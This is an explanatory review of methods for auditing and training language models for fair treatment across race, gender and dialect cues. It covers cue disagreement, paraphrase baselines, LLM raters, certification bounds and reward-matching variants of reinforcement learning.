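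Many audits rely on one kind of cue. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, put statements such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" in front of 30 requests for career advice. They collected one answer to each version from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", with younger men. Anyone acting on this result should first ask whether a man's name would have had the same effect as the statement, and how much the hedging varies when the prompt changes in some unimportant way.

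### One question with four cues

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four kinds of cue for race and gender in the United States. They took their questions from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which had placed different users' earlier conversations before the same question and compared a model's probabilities of "yes" and "no". In one question, a user who has been losing weight for two days asks whether to go to the doctor. With cues for a Black user, the prompt changes like this:

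| Cue | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Name | A memory note before the question gives the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss" |
| Earlier conversation | An exchange about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power comes before the question |
| Explicit statement | A memory note before the question reads "User is a Black male" |

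Tonneau and colleagues built 4,440 health questions, 5,000 salary questions and 5,000 legal questions by varying symptoms, jobs, legal situations and cities. The models had to answer the health and legal questions with "yes" or "no" and the salary questions with a number. The researchers chose cases in which the right answer does not depend on race or gender. The salary questions, for instance, give the job, the city, and the user's education and experience.

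They then combined every question with 200 names from each of three published lists, 200 conversations from each of two datasets, 23 explicit statements, and one translation into the dialect AAVE. GPT-5 nano wrote the translations, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated fragments and corrected two. This made 14.8 million prompts, but the total is a poor measure of how well the study covers each cue, because nearly 98% of the prompts contain a name or a conversation and only 14,440, or 0.1%, are in AAVE.

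The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's frontier model at the end of 2025. They ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off to save money.

### How far the cues agree

Let p_c(q) be a model's average answer to question q with cue c, which is either the share of "yes" answers or the average salary. Let p_0(q) be its average answer with no cue. The shift that the cue causes is

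s_c(q) = p_c(q) − p_0(q).

Each cue thus has a list of shifts, one per question. To compare two cues, Tonneau and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between their lists. It is 1 if the shifts under one cue are an exact linear function, with positive slope, of the shifts under the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The averages over tasks and models were:

| Lists of shifts compared | Correlation |
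|---|---|
| Same group, two different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, two different conversation datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

In the last two rows, changing the kind of cue altered the pattern of answers much more than changing the group did. The lists of names gave nearly the same result even though they share few names, so an auditor will learn little from trying a second list. Trying a second kind of cue is a much better check.

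The 0.98 correlation does not show that the models treated Black and White users equally. Adding a constant to every number in a list does not change its correlation with another list. If a model were five percentage points less likely to send Black users to the doctor than White users on every question, the shifts for the two groups would still correlate perfectly.

The no-cue answers are also a problem, because every shift subtracts the same p_0(q), which comes from three runs at most. If no cue had any effect and the answers varied only by chance, the shifts for two name lists would still have a correlation close to 1, because an average over a hundred names contains little noise and both sets of shifts would consist almost entirely of the same error in p_0(q). The dialect average rests on one prompt per question. If it were as noisy as p_0(q), its shifts would in that case correlate with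 those for names at 1/√2, or about 0.71. The published figure for dialect is lower, so dialect probably does have an effect of its own. But some of the gap between 0.99 and 0.49 may come from the number of prompts behind each average. Collecting separate no-cue answers for each cue would remove the shared error.

Cues look more alike when the correlation is calculated without subtracting a no-cue answer. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models, using about 10.5 million answers to questions about health, law, salaries, politics and personal disputes. It found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96, but calculated them from the answers themselves, so they partly reflect differences between questions. A model that recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for a paper cut will do so under almost any cue, and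 this alone produces a high correlation.

### When the gap changes direction

An auditor usually wants to know which group does better, and by how much. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 depending on the identity cue. If the model told 30% of White users that they had been treated illegally, these ratios would correspond to 28.8% and 30.7% of Black users. Audits of the same model with the same questions would therefore report a bias against Black users or in their favour, depending on which of these cues they used.

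These gaps are small. In a smaller rerun, the overall share of "yes" answers to legal questions ranged from 27% to 38% across the cues, so the kind of cue mattered far more than the race it signalled. The gap was larger for salary advice from OLMo 2. Under the dialect cue, the ratio was 0.92, which would turn a recommendation of $90,000 into $82,800. Under the most favourable cue, it was 1.006, which would give about $90,500.

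For both race and gender, in eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This is a fairly weak standard, because eight cues make 28 pairs and a single reversed pair is enough. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also counted how often a single cue would lead to a different conclusion from the majority of cues. This happened in 23 of 71 cases (32%) for race and 14 of 62 (23%) for gender.

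They describe these as cases in which an audit would misstate the direction of the gap, which goes slightly too far. Each cue could lead to one of three conclusions, including parity, so some disagreements are between a small gap and no gap. The majority also favours names, because the three name lists count as three cues and nearly always agree. So it is unsurprising that names rarely departed from the majority, while dialect did in six of nine combinations.

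The study by Weeber and colleagues supports the main finding with other cues and more models. They tested for differences by age, gender and race on each of eight tasks, for a total of 24 combinations. When a name in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) was the cue, they found a significant difference in one combination. When the user's own message stated the identity explicitly, they found significant differences in 20. When the cue was an earlier conversation with a real person, they found them in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. On two tasks, the gap between Black and White users changed direction between conversations and explicit statements. With so many answers, even small gaps can be significant, so these counts don't measure how large the gaps were.

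### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that cues differ in how strongly a model associates them with a group. The researchers gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black or White, or to answer "unknown". The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model guessed "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
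|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

An audit may therefore find no gap between Black and White names only because the model didn't infer race from them. That result is reassuring about users whose names are the only cue to their race, but not about users who state their race. The model's guesses about race are imperfect evidence, since its answer to a direct question about race need not match whatever influences its advice.

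The second explanation is that each cue also changes other features of the prompt. An earlier conversation lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288 and raised its reading level by about five school grades. AAVE left the length unchanged and lowered the reading level by about two thirds of a grade. In regressions that held the question fixed, reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. The race the model guessed predicted them in seven, usually better than the race the cue was meant to signal. These are correlations, though, and most of what makes the cues differ is still unknown. For Llama, all the predictors together explained less than 5% of the variation.

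The topic of the earlier conversation may explain part of the differences between groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that models were more likely to recommend a doctor to users who had been discussing animals and pets. The reason isn't obvious, but if one group discusses pets more often, its members will get that advice more often even if the model has no information about who they are. Overall, the study found that differences between groups were often statistically significant but limited in size.

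OLMo 2 is the clearest example of a gap that does not depend on identifying the user's group. It never predicted that a user writing in AAVE was Black, yet its gaps under the dialect cue were the largest of any model. The lower salary recommendations must therefore have come from the form of the language. This affects how one would fix the problem, but an AAVE speaker who follows the advice still asks for too little money.

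### Choosing what to compare an identity edit with

If rewording a question can change a model's answer, a changed answer after an identity edit does not show that identity was the cause. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference, about 137 answers against 130, could easily be due to chance.

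A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers less often overall than the smaller model, but it responded somewhat more to the gender swap than to the paraphrase. The swap changed 7.4% of its answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a statistically significant difference.

Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference. Measuring the effect of a patient's gender requires assuming that it doesn't matter how the gender is changed. But a text can convey gender through a pronoun, a title, a name or the phrase "patient gender: female", and each of these also changes the words, their grammar and their usual associations. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, which changes gender and wording together. The disagreement between identity cues is the same problem on a larger scale, since a name and a dialect are very different ways to signal that a user is Black.

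Their remedy is to compare each identity edit with a harmless edit of the same size:

1. Count the tokens that the identity edit changes, as a share of the original text.
2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original so that the meaning stays the same and the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of that figure. If 50 attempts fail, keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.
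3. Measure how far each edit moves the model's answer from its answer to the original.
4. Test whether the identity edit moves the answer further on average.

In one example, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Changing her gender alters one of the message's 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase also alters one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is. The sizes have to match because larger paraphrases change more answers, so comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would make almost any model look unbiased. On the question of whether a patient can manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%.

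For the third step, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence d, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For prompt i, let p be the original, p′ the identity edit and p″ the paraphrase. The paired test asks whether the average of

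Δ_i = d(p_i, p_i′) − d(p_i, p_i″)

is above zero. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.95 for the original, 0.85 after the gender swap and 0.93 after the paraphrase. The answer is "yes" every time, so counting changed answers would find nothing. The divergences are about 0.021 and 0.001, so Δ_i is 0.020. Pairing the two edits prompt by prompt also keeps a few unusually difficult questions from distorting the comparison.

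### Few effects in triage and a real one in biographies

Yang and colleagues used this method to reanalyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 medical cases with three questions each. An earlier study had concluded that models were sensitive to the patient's gender and writing style. The reanalysis covered four edits (swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language), two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change. Only five of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model, so neither gender edit produced a significant result.

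The figure of 5 in 120 makes the evidence against a gender effect look stronger than it is. The five measures use the same answers, so the 120 tests cover only 24 combinations of edit, question and model, two of which had a significant result. One hundred cases are also too few to find a small effect, especially as the smaller model answered "yes" to 99 of them on one question. Yang and colleagues also used a strict threshold, dividing the usual 5% by 12 to allow for repeated testing. Finally, a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly. A doctor might reasonably care whether an ache is "fairly" or "somewhat" intense, and the gender swap would then be compared with an edit that should itself have some effect.

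The choice of comparison mattered. Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with asking the original question again, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In this test, 14 of the 24 combinations showed an effect beyond that variation, including two for the gender swap on the larger model. Twelve of those 14 showed no effect beyond that of the paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the paraphrase may not account for the whole difference in results.

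The method can detect a real gender effect. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked it for each person's profession. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 30 biographies. But changing a biography's subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which multiplies the odds by 0.6. The model was usually so confident that this rarely changed its answer. The effect was still easy to detect because the test accounted for direction. Paraphrases shift the odds either way, so their effects tend to cancel out, while the gender swap consistently shifted them towards the stereotype.

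Most of the negative results come from tests that ignored direction. For example, Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, the benchmark of loan decisions and dates, on the same two Llama models. On the larger one, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yet none of the 14 comparisons between demographic groups showed an effect distinguishable from that of a paraphrase. These tests measured only how far the answer moved in each scenario. An identity edit might raise the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest. The test would find no difference because both edits move the answer equally far, even though only the identity edit consistently favours a group. The reanalysis therefore doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

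### Biased by identity, or unequal to two users?

A patient whose diagnosis changes with her gender is not helped by knowing that a paraphrase might have changed it too. This objection is correct, but Yang and colleagues ask a different question, whether a model is especially sensitive to identity, and answering it requires a baseline. Individual fairness requires that two similar users get similar answers, regardless of what causes a difference. If the gender swap changes 14.9% of answers, pair consistency is 85.1%, and subtracting the paraphrase rate would not make any of the pairs whose answers changed consistent.

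The paraphrase results also count against the model. Two patients who describe the same symptoms in slightly different words are similar for the purpose of diagnosis, so the original and its paraphrase form another constraint pair. The model fails on 14.1% of these pairs, which makes it unreliable for everyone.

The baseline is still useful for choosing a remedy. If gender matters no more than wording, training the model to ignore gender would leave most of the instability in place, and making its answers steadier in general would be better. The direction of the changes shows which gender gets worse answers. Suppose that each of the 137 changed answers is right for one gender and wrong for the other. If men get the right answer in 70 cases and women in 67, accuracy differs by 0.3 percentage points. If the split is 110 to 27, it differs by nine points. The share of changed answers is 14.9%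 in both cases, so an audit that reports only this share cannot distinguish them.

A chatbot can give two users different answers without treating either unfairly. The framework of Dwork and colleagues compares the probabilities of each outcome, not single outcomes. If a chatbot answers "yes" half the time to both users, their answers will differ in half of all trials, though it treats them identically. An audit that collects one answer per prompt counts these differences as unequal treatment. Users may fairly complain about medical advice that depends on luck, but the problem is unreliability rather than unfairness.

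Dialect is a special case because the wording is itself the cue. A paraphrase into other standard English can show whether AAVE changes answers more than any rewording would. But a standard English speaker's phrasing might raise the answer in some conversations and lower it in others, whereas an AAVE speaker's dialect may shift it in the same direction every time. A persistent disadvantage is unfair even if it is no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

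### Labels, puzzles and names

An audit also needs a suitable comparison when it hides the identity to see whether a model behaves differently. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, suspected that models are more careful when a prompt looks like a fairness test. They used 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each about a person whom the decision would help or harm. The identity is that person's, not the user's.

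Each dilemma came in three forms. The neutral form gave no identity. The direct form labelled four people by gender and race and asked what to do if one of them was the person in the dilemma. The puzzled form replaced the labels with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", which have only one solution. The measure of harm is the share of dilemmas in which the model switched to the option that was worse for the person when given an identity, counting only dilemmas in which it chose the better option without one.

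On average over 13 models, this share was 4.4 percentage points higher with hard puzzles than with direct labels. The share of opposite switches, in the person's favour, rose by only 0.9 points. The models almost always solved the puzzles, so errors about the person's identity do not explain the difference. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that fairness tests with explicit labels overstate how fair models are.

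The results by group make the conclusion less certain. A group's net score is the rate of switches in its favour minus the rate of switches against it. From direct labels to puzzles, this score fell from −0.1 to −5.1 for Hispanic people, from +2.8 to −0.1 for white people and from +0.5 to −2.7 for men. The gap between white and Black people barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Something about the puzzles lowered the scores of nearly every group, and this need not be discrimination.

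The effort of solving a puzzle is one possible explanation for the shift. Shafiei and colleagues tested this with names and a puzzle that had no demographic content. The puzzle accounted for most of the shift in smaller open models, but the researchers attribute the shift in frontier models to the missing label. Names without a puzzle also moved most models in the same direction, so the puzzle can't be the whole explanation. This has yet to be tested with dialect or long conversations.

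### A worked plan for an audit

A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot gives Black and White patients the same advice about when to see a doctor could proceed as follows.

1. Collect 500 questions and have clinicians remove any for which race is relevant. Audit the chatbot that patients will use, with its actual instructions and memory, since the bare model may behave differently.
2. Choose the cues that patients are likely to give. A hospital chatbot probably has the patient's name and earlier messages, and some patients will write in AAVE. Include an explicit statement too, as a check on what happens when the model certainly has the information.
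3. Give each cue its own control. For names, compare two names from the same group. For earlier conversations, compare two people from the same group, and match topics in both the test and the control. For explicit statements, use an irrelevant note of the same length, such as one about the patient's favourite sport. For dialect, use a standard English paraphrase that changes as many tokens.
4. For every question and every pair of versions, find the difference g between the probabilities of the advice to see a doctor. Make g positive when the Black patient is more likely to get this advice.
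5. Report the average of g, which gives the direction of the gap, and the average of |g|, which measures how differently the chatbot treats two patients. Do the same for the controls. Also report how many pairs exceed a tolerance fixed in advance, such as five percentage points.

If the hospital can see only the chatbot's answers, it has to estimate the probabilities by repeating each prompt. Ten repetitions are too few, because two patients who both have a 50% chance of a "yes" will appear to differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance. With 1,000 repetitions, this falls to about two points. The controls need the same number of repetitions as the identity pairs so that chance inflates the measured differences in both equally.

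Five hundred questions are enough for the direction of the gap. If g typically varies by ten points between questions, the average is accurate to within about 0.9 points either way. To calculate such margins, the hospital should resample whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. The results might look like this (the figures are invented, in percentage points):

| Cue | Average of g | Average of \|g\| | Average of \|g\| in controls |
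|---|---|---|---|
| Names | +0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Earlier conversation | −0.3 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Explicit statement | +2.5 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Dialect | −4.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

When the audit uses names as the identity cue, it finds no sign of racial bias, but the scores for two patients with the same complaint still differ by five points on average. When it uses earlier conversations instead, the average difference is twelve points, regardless of the patients' race. The hospital should make the chatbot more consistent, perhaps by having it ignore earlier conversations when answering a new medical question.

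The dialect row would pass a test based only on the size of the change, because AAVE changes the answers hardly more than a paraphrase does. But it shifts them mostly in one direction, and patients who write in AAVE are four points less likely to be told to see a doctor. If the average of g in the paraphrase control is near zero, this is a disadvantage for AAVE speakers and needs correcting, even if the chatbot never infers anyone's race. Explicit statements have the opposite effect. Averaging the four values of g gives −0.4, which would hide both gaps, so the hospital should report the result for each cue separately.

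## Comparing and training open-ended answers

The audits so far mostly reduced a chatbot's answer to "yes", "no" or a number, which makes it easy to tell whether two answers agree. But people usually ask chatbots for longer replies, such as a savings plan or a cover letter, and two of these almost never match word for word. An auditor therefore has to judge which replies are alike, as well as which prompts are. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, judging replies means choosing D, the distance between outputs. For a page of advice, this is about as hard as choosing d, the metric for inputs.

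Wording is a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing. "See a doctor today" and "Get medical help this afternoon" give the same advice but have no words in common. "You should see a doctor" and "You should not see a doctor" give opposite advice but share five of their six words. *SCOPE* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash five pairs of questions that differed only in the racial group they mentioned. The two replies in each pair gave a similar overall account, but their explanations differed and their words overlapped only modestly.

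Two replies can also give much the same advice and still treat the users differently. In an example from Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, one user reads "You should take the lead on visible projects" and another reads "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities". Their measure, the number of hedging words per 100 words, would detect this difference, but it cannot distinguish needless hedging from caution the question calls for.

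The cut-off chosen for a similarity score can decide the result. In CAFFE, Parziale and colleagues count a fairness bug when the semantic similarity of two replies falls below 0.9. They chose between three similarity measures by checking which found bugs most consistently at this threshold, a test that favours measures sensitive to harmless rewording. Human judgements also vary with the grader. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders judged 26% of paired replies biased, but some found bias significantly more often than others.

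### Word overlap and sentiment

A scoring tool's ratings may themselves depend on which group a text names. *FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) describes a toxicity classifier that rated a sentence about a bigoted man 14% more likely to be toxic when the sentence called him black instead of white. The paper's method therefore makes both texts about the same person before comparing them. For example, a model continues "John is a man working as a doctor" and "Jane is a woman working as a doctor". GPT-3.5 then rewrites John's continuation to be about Jane, and the method compares the result with Jane's original continuation.

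Two continuations of the same prompt also differ by chance, so the method samples many of each. Let B be the average difference between John's rewritten continuations and Jane's, and let V_John and V_Jane be the average differences within each set. The score is

F = B² / (V_John × V_Jane),

which is about 1 when the name makes no more difference than chance. For InstructGPT, the largest of the six older models tested, F was 1.04 for word overlap and 1.09 for sentiment. The word-overlap figures show why the first number is so small. On a scale where 1 means no words in common, John's continuations differed from one another by 0.79, Jane's by 0.81, and the two sets from each other by 0.81. Nearly all of the measured difference was ordinary variation in wording.

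The score also does not show what differed, whereas a list of common phrases showed that finance and technology came up more often for John, and family, hobbies and kindness for Jane. Like the paraphrase baseline of Yang and colleagues, the method separates the effect of identity from other variation, but it accounts only for chance, not for changes in the prompt's wording.

Rewriting a reply can introduce errors, just as rewriting an input can. In one published example, GPT-3.5 changed "you forget something" to "you don't forget something". The filters accept this rewrite because nearly all the other words are the same.

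### A language model as rater

A language model can compare the content of two replies. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six OpenAI models on real requests from ChatGPT users, changing only the user's stored name. They then gave GPT-4o both replies, without revealing which went to whom, and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype and, if so, which assignment would be harmful. When an earlier version of the prompt revealed the groups, GPT-4o labelled almost any difference harmful.

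The measure subtracts the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will match the stereotype by chance and a quarter will reverse it, so the net score is zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates are 36% and 16%, and the net score is 20%.

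On random English prompts, the average net score for gender was below 0.1% for every model, but scores were higher on particular tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored above 2% when users asked for a story. GPT-4o mini's scores were roughly twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions.

The rater's reliability varied by group: its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for Black and white users, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white users. Another rater, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 0.69 on the Hispanic and white pairs, so the method can do better on them with a different rater. The rater's question is also narrow because it covers only harmful stereotypes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* points out that the question is the same for every task, whether or not the task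 warrants different answers.

### Bounds on the chance of a biased reply

A test that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, therefore report lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's replies are unbiased. They put the same random string of tokens before each group's version of a prompt, collect the replies, and have a bias detector label the whole set biased or unbiased. After 50 trials, they use a standard formula to calculate the bounds with 95% confidence.

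For GPT-4, the bounds on the probability of an unbiased result averaged 0.92 and 1.0 across 250 sentence-completion tasks that differed in gender. Most other models had nearly the same bounds, largely because of the sample size. With 50 trials, the lower bound cannot exceed 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93, even if every result is unbiased. A lower bound of 0.99 would take at least 368 trials, all unbiased. The bounds were more informative where bias was common. For Vicuna-13B, an older open model, they averaged 0.71 and 0.92 on stereotypes about Black and white people.

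The guarantee applies to the detector's labels, which matched people's in only 76% of cases on the gender tasks. It also covers only the chosen distribution of prompts, such as questions that begin with random tokens, which few users write. Prefixes adapted from known ways of defeating safety training lowered the bounds much further for some models. A refusal counts as unbiased, so a chatbot that refuses everything would get the best possible certificate, just as a constant classifier gets perfect pair consistency.

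### Pairs labelled by what a correct answer needs

These methods measure gaps between replies but do not reduce them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, an October 2026 paper mainly from Meta, tries to train a model to give equivalent replies when identity is irrelevant.

The researchers took requests from four public datasets and had the language model Kimi K2.5 write two versions of each, differing only in race (black or white) or gender. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the pairs and labelled them under a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

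| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the identity where it is relevant | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The agnostic label is a sensible addition to a yes-or-no similarity function because it keeps doubtful cases out of the constraint set. But some of the invariant labels are disputable. In one pair, the user asks how to help "white grandma" or "black grandma" find a Medicare plan. People seldom mention race in such a question unless they think it matters, so a reader could reasonably take the prompt as a request for tailored advice. The pairs also state identity outright, and the chatbot audits found that models can respond quite differently when names or dialect signal it instead.

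### Why reinforcement learning widened the gaps

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that mention no person. The fine-tuned model treated groups alike but was unhelpful. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model, a separate network that predicts which replies people prefer, scored the replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the replies more helpful but also increased the differences between groups.

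To find out why, the researchers took replies that contained none of the race or gender words on their list and scored each one under both versions of its prompt. On average, the same reply scored 0.243 points higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one.

This average advantage of 0.24 cannot affect training, because the training method, GRPO, compares a reply only with other replies to the same prompt, and all of them receive it. But the advantage also depended on which prompt had produced the reply. Replies written for the white prompt gained 0.331 from being scored under the white prompt rather than the black one, while replies written for the black prompt gained only 0.153. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus that a reply receives under its own prompt. For gender the bonus was about 0.15. The bonus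 does affect training, because it raises the scores of replies tailored to the named group relative to other replies to the same prompt.

The test shows an incentive to tailor replies, but not how much of the later gap that incentive caused. The starting model's replies were unhelpful, and richer replies could have differed more even without the incentive.

Eloundou and colleagues found the opposite effect. Across four OpenAI models, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning than before. They measured only harmful stereotypes in response to names, whereas the Meta study counted subtler differences in response to stated identities. The OpenAI models had also gone through ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and other safeguards may have contributed to the reduction. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase or reduce bias,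 depending on the reward and the starting model.

### Matching words or rewards

The researchers tried four changes to GRPO, applying each to invariant pairs.

Response matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, given the same reply so far. This resembles CLP applied at every word. It also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she", and can miss important ones because it averages over the whole reply. If the probabilities have a divergence of 0.5 at five words out of 500 and match elsewhere, the average is 0.005. One published pair about saving money had an average of 0.0052, although the reply to the white user began by saying that race had no bearing on savings goals, while the reply to the Black user recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches.

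Reward symmetrisation scores each reply under both prompts, changing its race or gender words to match the other prompt, and uses the average as the reward. A reply that scores well only under its own prompt therefore gets a lower reward. But the average does not penalise the gap between the two scores, so scores of 10 and 2 give a higher reward than scores of 5 and 5. Models trained this way added whole paragraphs about identity. One told a woman choosing a mortgage that women often prefer fixed rates, but made no such remark to the man. The researchers suggest that this kind of commentary scores well under both prompts.

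Reward expectation matching compares the average rewards of the two sets of replies. It adds the penalty

½(μ − μ′)²,

where μ is the average reward for replies to one prompt and μ′ the average for the other. In practice, this adjusts the reward of each reply. Suppose replies to the woman average 7 and replies to the man average 5. At the strength the researchers used, a reply to the woman that scores one point above her average loses 0.2, and a reply to the man that scores one point above his gains 0.2. The penalty by itself can be satisfied by making the woman's replies worse, though the ordinary reward still favours better replies to both.

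### Scoring both replies under one prompt

Comparing μ with μ′ assumes that a score of 7 means the same thing under both prompts, but reward models give no such assurance. They learn from people's choices between two replies to the same prompt x, and model the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding 5 to every reward under one prompt fits the training data equally well. Here is an invented example with two possible replies:

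| Reply | Reward under the woman's prompt | Reward under the man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 | 3 |
| Brief | 6 | 1 |

Under either prompt, the detailed reply scores 2 points higher, so the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer it. Suppose the chatbot gives every woman the brief reply and every man the detailed one. The women's replies average 6 and the men's 3, so reward expectation matching would lower the reward for better replies to women, even though women already get the worse replies.

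The transformed version scores both sets of replies under the same prompt. Under the woman's prompt, her brief reply scores 6 and the man's detailed reply, reworded to refer to a woman, scores 8. Under the man's prompt, her reply scores 1 and his scores 3. In both comparisons, the woman's reply scores 2 points lower, so training now pushes in the right direction. If everyone received the same mixture of replies, both gaps would be zero.

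Equal scores still do not guarantee equal treatment. If the chatbot recommends a fixed-rate mortgage to women and a variable-rate one to men, and the two replies score the same under either prompt, the penalty is zero.

The rewording is itself a word swap, so we must decide again which differences count, this time in the outputs. Fixed rules exchange "black" and "white", titles, pronouns and gendered nouns. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", the rules need a heuristic based on the neighbouring words. They also change everyone in the reply, so a man's advice to his son becomes a woman's advice to her daughter. As with swaps in prompts, true statements can become false, and indirect cues stay unchanged. A reply that directs a Black user to the National Urban League would still do so after the swap, with only the word "Black" changed. The reward model might then give it a lower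 score for the white user, which would discourage the recommendation whether or not it was useful.

### Which gains carried over

The researchers trained each version on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating the split so that every pair was tested. Three language models that were not used in training rated the replies for consistent advice, assumed ability, tone and the absence of unrequested comments about identity. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored lowest on all four criteria, and transformed reward expectation matching did best overall. In the Medicare example, the ordinary model's reply described "culturally competent" support as necessary for helping a Black grandmother, while its reply about a white grandmother only explained how to find a plan. The transformed version gave fairly similar practical advice for both.

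The ratings have some weaknesses. Each rater received one reply at a time and had to estimate how its assessment would change for the other group, so it could miss a difference between two replies that each look neutral, such as the different mortgage recommendations. The raters gave identical scores 81% of the time on the starting model's replies to invariant pairs, but their agreement beyond chance was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.26). The researchers also chose the matching penalty's strength partly by its effect on these ratings for the transformed version, which may have favoured it slightly over the other methods.

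The next table compares the transformed version with ordinary reinforcement learning. The last column is for models trained on a mixture of invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no person, with the matching penalty applied only to the invariant pairs.

| Test | Trained on invariant pairs | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended replies, identity irrelevant | Better | Better |
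| Multiple-choice questions that call for equal treatment | Better | Better |
| Gap in yes-or-no decisions (DiscrimEval) | Smaller | About the same |
| Reward on prompts that mention no person | About the same | About the same |
| Open-ended replies, identity relevant | Not reported | Better |
| Multiple-choice questions that call for a difference | Not reported | Worse |

The improvement on equal-treatment questions is good evidence of transfer, because the model had not trained on multiple-choice questions. The DiscrimEval result is weaker. Even when training used only invariant pairs, reward expectation matching left a much larger gap than the starting model had, and the benefit disappeared with the mixture. The result for the mixture matters more in practice, because a deployed chatbot has to handle both kinds of request.

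Like response matching, ordinary reinforcement learning could look better on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended replies. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about stereotypes, the model trained this way looked no more biased than the others, but its open-ended replies were the worst.

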